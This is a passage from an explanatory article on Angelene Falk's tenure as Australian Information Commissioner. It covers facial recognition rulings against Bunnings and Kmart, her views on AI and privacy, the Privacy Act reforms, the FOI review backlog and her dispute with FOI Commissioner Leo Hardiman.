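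On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which had replaced the AAT, overturned the most important part of Kind's ruling (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). It agreed that Bunnings had collected sensitive information from every visitor, however briefly, and had not told customers properly or assessed the risks in a structured way. But it found that Bunnings did not need consent, because exceptions in the Act allow collection to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity. The tribunal asked whether Bunnings could reasonably have believed the technology was necessary, which is probably an easier test to meet than Kind's test of whether it was necessary. It took into account how often repeat offenders were violent and that Bunnings sells axes and drills.

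Kind did not appeal. In the *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study, not as general permission. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* expresses more concern. The tribunal's reasoning depended heavily on Bunnings' particular circumstances, so Kind's reading seems better for now.

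Kmart's case could clarify how far the exceptions extend. Bright Law's *Privacy and facial recognition technology* reports that the company used the technology in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to catch people making fraudulent returns. It scanned everyone who entered, including people who did not intend to return anything. In August 2025 Kind found this disproportionate, given the value of the fraud, the company's profits and the system's limited effectiveness. This time she considered what the company could reasonably have believed, according to SBS News' *Unlawful*, so her decision may be easier to defend. The tribunal is due to hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027 (OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*).

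### Falk's views on AI

Falk discussed AI mainly as a privacy problem, and as a source of discrimination and surveillance. She thought the law relied too much on people reading a notice and agreeing to it. In her May 2021 speech *Fair, flexible, fundamental*, she said that social media privacy policies averaged more than 6,000 words and that only 31% of Australians normally read online privacy policies. More than half of those who did were not confident they had understood them.

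Falk proposed requiring organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, whether or not someone had clicked "agree". The existing law required fair collection, and her proposal would extend the duty to use and disclosure. By March 2024 she was describing the test as a set of questions about whether a use of information would cause harm, whether it was proportionate, and whether there was a less intrusive way. Her example of a practice that would fail was Facebook's old experiment in which it changed what users saw to see whether this affected their emotions, which the company believed its privacy policy allowed (AMI's *Be worried* (2024)).

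Reasonable people disagree about fairness, which complicates this proposal. Falk thought Clearview's scraping was unfair and the AAT did not, although both were considering the same company under the same law. A broader duty would give the commissioner more grounds to act but would not settle such disputes in advance.

In the 2021 speech, Falk suggested restricting or banning certain uses of data, such as profiling children for advertising, inappropriate surveillance and scraping. After the Clearview ruling, she again called for limits on scraping and questioned whether online platforms were doing enough to stop it. In August 2023, the OAIC and 11 other privacy regulators said in a joint statement that social media companies and operators of other websites must take reasonable steps to protect personal information on their sites from unlawful scraping.

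Generative AI made the issue more pressing, because developers often build these systems from scraped data. Falk told an industry forum in March 2024 that the Privacy Act already applied to AI. But she said there was a "deficit", because sensitive information, such as health details, should be collected with consent, and developers do not ask for consent when they scrape data. She also wanted organisations to be able to explain automated decisions instead of blaming a "black box". Only 15% of Australians in her office's survey were comfortable with businesses using AI to make decisions about them, though human oversight made people more comfortable.

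Falk's background in discrimination law is clearest in her March 2022 interview with a media lawyers' journal. She warned that gendered patterns in data sets could bias AI decisions against women and disadvantage other groups, and that targeted advertising could exclude women from opportunities. She also said facial recognition and location tracking could harm women disproportionately. According to the OAIC transcript, she proposed privacy by design, or building protections into a system from the start. The AFP's missing assessment is a good example of what she wanted to prevent. But privacy by design alone would not remove bias from a data set, which also requires testing how a system treats different groups.

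### What became law

In February 2023, a government review published 116 proposals for changing the Privacy Act. The first set of reforms, passed in 2024, dealt with 23 of them, according to Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026). On 31 August 2026, the government released a draft bill for a second set. The table shows the status, as of early December 2026, of changes that Falk had proposed or supported.

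| Change | Position |
|---|---|
| Higher maximum penalties | Law since December 2022 |
| More openness about automated decisions | Included in the 2024 Act |
| A right for individuals to sue over privacy | Partly achieved: the 2024 Act lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy |
| Stronger protection for children online | The OAIC must publish a binding code by 10 December 2026 |
| A duty to handle information fairly and reasonably | In the draft bill |
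| A right to have personal information deleted | In the draft bill |
| Specific limits on scraping | Not law: the general privacy principles still apply |

Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026) describes the parts of the 2024 Act on automated decisions and the right to sue. The most important of Falk's proposals, the fair and reasonable test, would replace several existing principles, including APP 3, according to Hamilton Locke's *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole*. APP 3 is central to the Clearview and Bunnings cases, so both rulings could become less useful as guides if the bill passes. Public consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* says the bill is still subject to further government consideration.

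## Freedom of information delays, the return to three commissioners and the end of Falk's term

While Falk took companies to court over privacy, her office fell further behind on freedom of information. It had 582 unfinished IC reviews in June 2018, three months after she took over, and about 2,000 when she left. The delays led to a court challenge, the resignation of an FOI Commissioner and a Senate inquiry that heard serious allegations about her leadership.

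### How an IC review works

People can ask for an IC review when an agency or minister refuses to release some or all of the documents they requested. They can also ask for one when the agency misses its legal deadline, which the Freedom of Information Act treats as a "deemed refusal" so that the applicant has a decision to challenge.

Staff check that the application is valid, decide whether to take it on and notify the agency. The office aimed to do this within four to six weeks, but the ABC, which is subject to FOI law, once heard about a review 14 months after the applicant requested it, according to Parliament of Australia's *Challenges to the functioning of the FOI system*. Both sides then make submissions. Many cases end without a ruling because the agency releases the documents or the applicant gives up. Otherwise a commissioner considers the request afresh and gives written reasons.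 An applicant who is still dissatisfied can go to the AAT, and can go there sooner if a commissioner declines to continue the review.

Formal decisions take the most work and are rare. They ended only 68 of the 1,519 reviews that the office closed in 2022–23.

### How the backlog grew

The table covers Falk's whole tenure. The figures up to 2022–23 come from the OAIC's *Inquiry into the operation of Commonwealth FOI laws* (2023), a set of briefing notes for a Senate hearing. The figures for 2023–24 come from the OAIC's *Annual report 2023–24* (2024), except for the number of unfinished reviews, which is calculated from the other figures.

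| Year | Received | Closed | Unfinished at 30 June | Unfinished and over a year old | Average months to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 802 | 610 | 582 | – | 6.7 |
| 2018–19 | 928 | 659 | 851 | 250 | 7.8 |
| 2019–20 | 1,067 | 829 | 1,089 | 459 | 8.1 |
| 2020–21 | 1,225 | 1,017 | 1,297 | 666 | 8.3 |
| 2021–22 | 1,955 | 1,376 | 1,876 | 919 | 6.4 |
| 2022–23 | 1,647 | 1,519 | 2,004 | 1,216 | 9.8 |
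| 2023–24 | 1,766 | 1,748 | about 2,020 | 1,157 | 15.5 |

The office closed more reviews each year but never as many as it received. The average time to close a review is a poor guide to the office's performance. It fell in 2021–22, when the backlog grew fastest, because staff were closing many simple cases. It rose sharply in Falk's last year, at least partly because staff were clearing some of the oldest cases.

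Deemed refusals account for most of the growth in applications. The office received 21 applications about them in 2017–18 and 1,107 in 2021–22, including 885 about the Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration. Applications about other decisions rose only from 781 to 848. Some deemed refusals turned into full disputes, but these figures suggest that the office was too small for its ordinary caseload before the surge.

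Falk tried to address the source of the surge by investigating Home Affairs in 2020 and later following up. The department told senators that the process had given it useful ideas. It began handling many requests for personal information under the Privacy Act, which does not require detailed reasons, and cut its own FOI backlog by 73%.

FOI staffing did not keep pace with the workload. In October 2019 Hampton, Falk's deputy, estimated that the FOI team of 19 needed nine more people, assuming applications would grow by 15% a year. By June 2023 the team had 22.4 full-time positions, about 14% of the office's total. The government's only FOI-specific funding since 2016 was A$3.9 million over four years, for an FOI Commissioner and three staff. In June 2022 Falk told the Attorney-General that the office had less money for FOI work than in 2014–15, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Challenges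 to the administration of the FOI regime*.

Delay could also change the outcome of a request. The office interpreted the Act as potentially excluding a minister's documents once the minister had left office, even if someone had requested them before then. Critics said this let a government escape scrutiny by reshuffling its ministers. By 2023 a separate Federal Court case was testing the interpretation.

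### Rex Patrick's court challenge

Rex Patrick, a former senator and frequent user of FOI law, asked the Federal Court to rule that the office had taken unreasonably long over seven of his applications for review, some of which had waited almost three years. In 2023 the court found the delays very significant but not legally unreasonable, because successive governments had underfunded the office. According to the Grata Fund, which supports public interest litigation, Patrick appealed to the Full Federal Court, arguing that the judge had not given proper effect to the Act's requirement of prompt access.

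The ruling did not find that Falk had broken the law, but it meant that a government could make long delays lawful by underfunding the regulator. Several witnesses at the later Senate inquiry wanted fixed time limits for reviews, partly to force governments to pay for enough staff.

### The dispute with Leo Hardiman

Leo Hardiman, a King's Counsel, became FOI Commissioner on 19 April 2022. He was responsible for FOI reviews, but Falk, as head of the office, controlled the staff and budget he needed to carry them out. On 6 March 2023 Hardiman announced that he would leave in May, about a year into a five-year term, because he lacked the power to make the changes that timely reviews required.

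Three weeks later the Senate set up an inquiry into the FOI system. Hardiman and Falk both gave evidence on 29 August. Hardiman's 18-page statement, which the OAIC later released with its own correspondence, blamed the office's culture entirely on Falk's leadership. She disputed many of his claims.

#### Money and staff

Hardiman agreed that the office needed more money but said Falk could have moved some of its existing funding to FOI. Most of that funding was for general running costs, so the law did not tie it to particular tasks. He compared the office's 22 or so FOI staff with about 36 in the corporate branch, and said a large privacy policy branch did mostly optional work. He came to believe that Falk would never put substantial extra resources into FOI unless the government had set money aside for it. He also thought it risky to blame the government alone for the delays in the Patrick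 case, because Patrick could reply that the office had other money to use.

Falk said she had given FOI more resources than the government had specifically provided for it, but could not spare enough to match the volume and complexity of the work. She had made eight budget bids in five years, and new privacy duties had made it harder to find savings. She noted that Hardiman had been actively involved in the Patrick case. He replied that she had kept the final say over the main legal arguments.

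The office's records partly support each of them. Hardiman's figure for corporate staff is about right if it includes the legal team, but that team ran all the office's litigation, including its privacy cases. The office also approved an extra A$650,000 for FOI in each of 2022–23 and 2023–24, and planned for about nine more staff in the second year. By June 2023 it had spent only A$66,000 of the first year's amount. Hardiman said Falk had first raised the possibility of extra money in early 2023 and wanted him to bring in outside lawyers within two weeks, which he thought unrealistic. He welcomed the money but said a significant backlog would remain when it ran out.

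On 23 February 2023 the head of the Attorney-General's Department told Falk and Hardiman that the May budget would contain no extra money for FOI. A deputy secretary who was at the meeting broadly confirmed Hardiman's account of it. Hardiman said this news, together with Falk's refusal to move resources, made his position untenable.

#### How the office presented its results

Hardiman accused the office of using its statistics to distract from the backlog. Many of the reviews it closed were deemed refusals, which he said took the equivalent of about two full-time staff, while few of the harder cases made progress. Falk answered that the statistics had always included all closed reviews, however they were closed.

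Her answer does not address his more specific complaint about the percentage of reviews finished within 12 months. In 2021–22 the office reported 83%, but this counted only reviews it had closed. Another 919 had waited more than a year and were unfinished. The committee also complained that annual reports before 2021–22 had not clearly shown how many cases were waiting. At a budget hearing in May 2023, however, Falk gave senators a full breakdown of unfinished cases by age.

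#### Falk's conduct

Hardiman described his working environment as "an autocracy affected by cycles of panic and chaotic demands". He said Falk treated FOI as less important than privacy and told him to stay out of managing the backlog. According to Crikey, he also testified that she demanded to know everything he was doing and wanted him to discuss FOI matters with her before deciding them. In his statement, he alleged she had told him after the 2022 election that she did not want the government to appoint a separate Privacy Commissioner.

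Falk denied telling Hardiman to stay out of management and described their discussions as "a collegiate exchange of information". She pointed out that he had helped restructure the FOI branch. Hardiman said that Falk agreed to his restructure after he explained it, and that by April 2023 it was helping staff finish more of the difficult cases. Falk also strongly rejected the claim that the office put FOI second.

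They also disagreed about how thorough reviews should be. Hardiman said Falk wanted them to "tick and flick" decisions that staff had drafted, and to send a large part of the backlog to the AAT. Falk said she had only suggested shorter written reasons, and had drafted a template for discussion before hearing that legal advice was against the idea. She said she had wanted to let applicants go to the AAT earlier where appropriate. Hardiman thought the regulator should do more limited reviews, but believed Parliament would have to change the law first.

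The most serious allegation concerned staff welfare. Hardiman said several FOI staff showed signs of stress and trauma, and that some had complained about the behaviour of very senior people. Falk recalled him raising "a workplace relationship matter" but understood that he did not want to pursue it. Staff surveys are inconclusive. Between 2022 and 2023 the proportion of FOI staff who wanted to leave within a year fell by 33 percentage points, but 44% still reported burnout. Hardiman was FOI Commissioner for most of that period, so he may deserve as much credit for the improvement as Falk.

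#### Whether Hardiman had warned her

Falk changed her evidence about whether Hardiman had foreshadowed his resignation. In May 2023 she told senators that he had not. Hardiman testified in August that he had warned her the previous September that he might have to resign if the office could not find more resources, and that she had nodded and agreed. Later that day Falk said she did recall him mentioning the possibility. When senators asked why she had not told them in May, she said it had not occurred to her then and his evidence had reminded her, the Goulburn Post reported.

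Hardiman said the conversation took place at the Sydney office in mid-September, while Falk remembered a video meeting towards the end of the year, so they may have been recalling different conversations. Either way, her answer in May was wrong. This does not show that she misled senators deliberately, but Hardiman's account of the exchange has held up better than hers.

### What the committee concluded

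The committee accepted Hardiman's reasons for resigning and found "a very solid foundation" for his view that he could not meaningfully reduce the backlog. It declined to rule on the conflicting evidence about Falk, which included allegations by Hardiman. In the Parliament of Australia's *Committee views and recommendations*, it called instead for an independent investigation into workplace behaviour at the office, reporting to the Attorney-General's Department.

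The committee thought the system itself was broken. Its main recommendations were to:

- move the FOI Commissioner to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies;
- replace full IC reviews with quicker ones that need no formal reasons;
- let applicants go straight to the AAT;
- set legal time limits for reviews.

Senators from the governing Labor Party dissented. They blamed the backlog on the previous government's funding cuts and accused the majority of reviving its plan to abolish the office. They defended the three-commissioner model and recommended that the government consider an independent review of the FOI Act (Parliament of Australia's *Dissenting Report by Government Members*).

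If FOI had moved to the Ombudsman, it would no longer have competed with privacy for money and attention within one office. But the FOI Commissioner would have had to compete with the Ombudsman's other work, and the committee acknowledged that the move would fail without adequate funding. The Australia Institute, a think tank, had warned that the Ombudsman might already have too many duties.

### The return to three commissioners

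The government began restoring the original three-commissioner structure before the inquiry held its hearings. On 3 May 2023 Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus announced that the government would appoint a separate Privacy Commissioner and an interim FOI Commissioner. Falk welcomed the decision, and the OAIC (2023) said she would remain head of the office. Her public support does not show whether Hardiman accurately described what she had told him privately a year earlier.

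Toni Pirani became acting FOI Commissioner on 20 May. She had worked in the public service for more than 35 years and had briefly acted in the same post in 2013. On 10 November Falk announced that she would not seek a third term (OAIC 2023). The only reason she gave was that she had served two terms. She said she wanted to spend her remaining time supporting the other commissioners and making use of a strategic review of the office.

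Dreyfus named the two permanent commissioners on 27 November. Elizabeth Tydd started as FOI Commissioner on 19 February 2024. She had spent ten years as Information Commissioner of New South Wales, where she led the state's information and privacy agency. Carly Kind started as Privacy Commissioner on 26 February. Kind, a human rights lawyer, had been legal director of the campaign group Privacy International and the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI.

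Falk gave up the post of Privacy Commissioner but remained Information Commissioner, so the other two commissioners still depended on her for staff and money, as Hardiman had. The office drew up rules that recognised each commissioner's independence and committed all three to leading the office together. Falk's term ended less than six months after the new arrangement began, which left little time to see whether the rules would prevent another such dispute.

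### The strategic review and the falling budget

The May 2023 budget gave the office A$44.3 million over four years for privacy work and a further A$9.2 million over two years for privacy in particular government programs. It added nothing specifically for FOI, as Falk told senators in *Senate estimates opening statement May 2023* (Falk, 2023). Much of the office's funding was temporary. Its total budget rose from A$33 million in 2022–23 to A$47 million in 2023–24, but was forecast to fall to A$31 million in 2024–25 and A$24 million in 2025–26.

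The budget also paid for the strategic review, which examined how the office operated and ended in February 2024. The Senate committee had wanted the review to cover the office's culture and leadership and whether money could be moved to FOI from other work, and had asked the government to publish the results. Falk (2024), in *Senate estimates opening statement March 2024*, said an implementation plan was due in April and that the office and the government were considering the review as part of the budget process. Several of the office's temporary grants were about to end.

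### The end of Falk's term

Tydd was acting as Information Commissioner when senators questioned the office in May 2024. The government chose her to succeed Falk permanently that August, and Pirani, who had previously acted as FOI Commissioner, was appointed to replace Tydd in that role. Falk's term ended on 15 August 2024.

In the annual report statement she signed that day, Falk called her six years in office "a great privilege". She listed privacy in digital health records and the Digital ID system among the office's newer responsibilities. She credited her staff with the office's achievements and praised Tydd and Pirani for their work on the FOI backlog.

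The statement also referred to an "exponential increase" in demand for the office's FOI and privacy services. This was out of date for FOI reviews, as applications had peaked in 2021–22 and were about 10% lower in her final year. Her claim of "notable strides" is better supported. The office made a record 207 formal review decisions in 2023–24, three times as many as the year before, and closed three times as many FOI complaints. The number of reviews more than a year old fell by about 5%, the first drop in at least five years. Even so, only 63% of the reviews the office closed that year were finished within 12 months, against a target of 80%.

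The separate privacy post has lasted into 2026, and Kind still held it that February, when the tribunal ruled on facial recognition at Bunnings. The future of FOI law was less settled. In an October 2025 submission to another Senate inquiry, this time into a bill to amend the FOI Act, the OAIC (2025) welcomed a public debate on how to modernise the FOI system.
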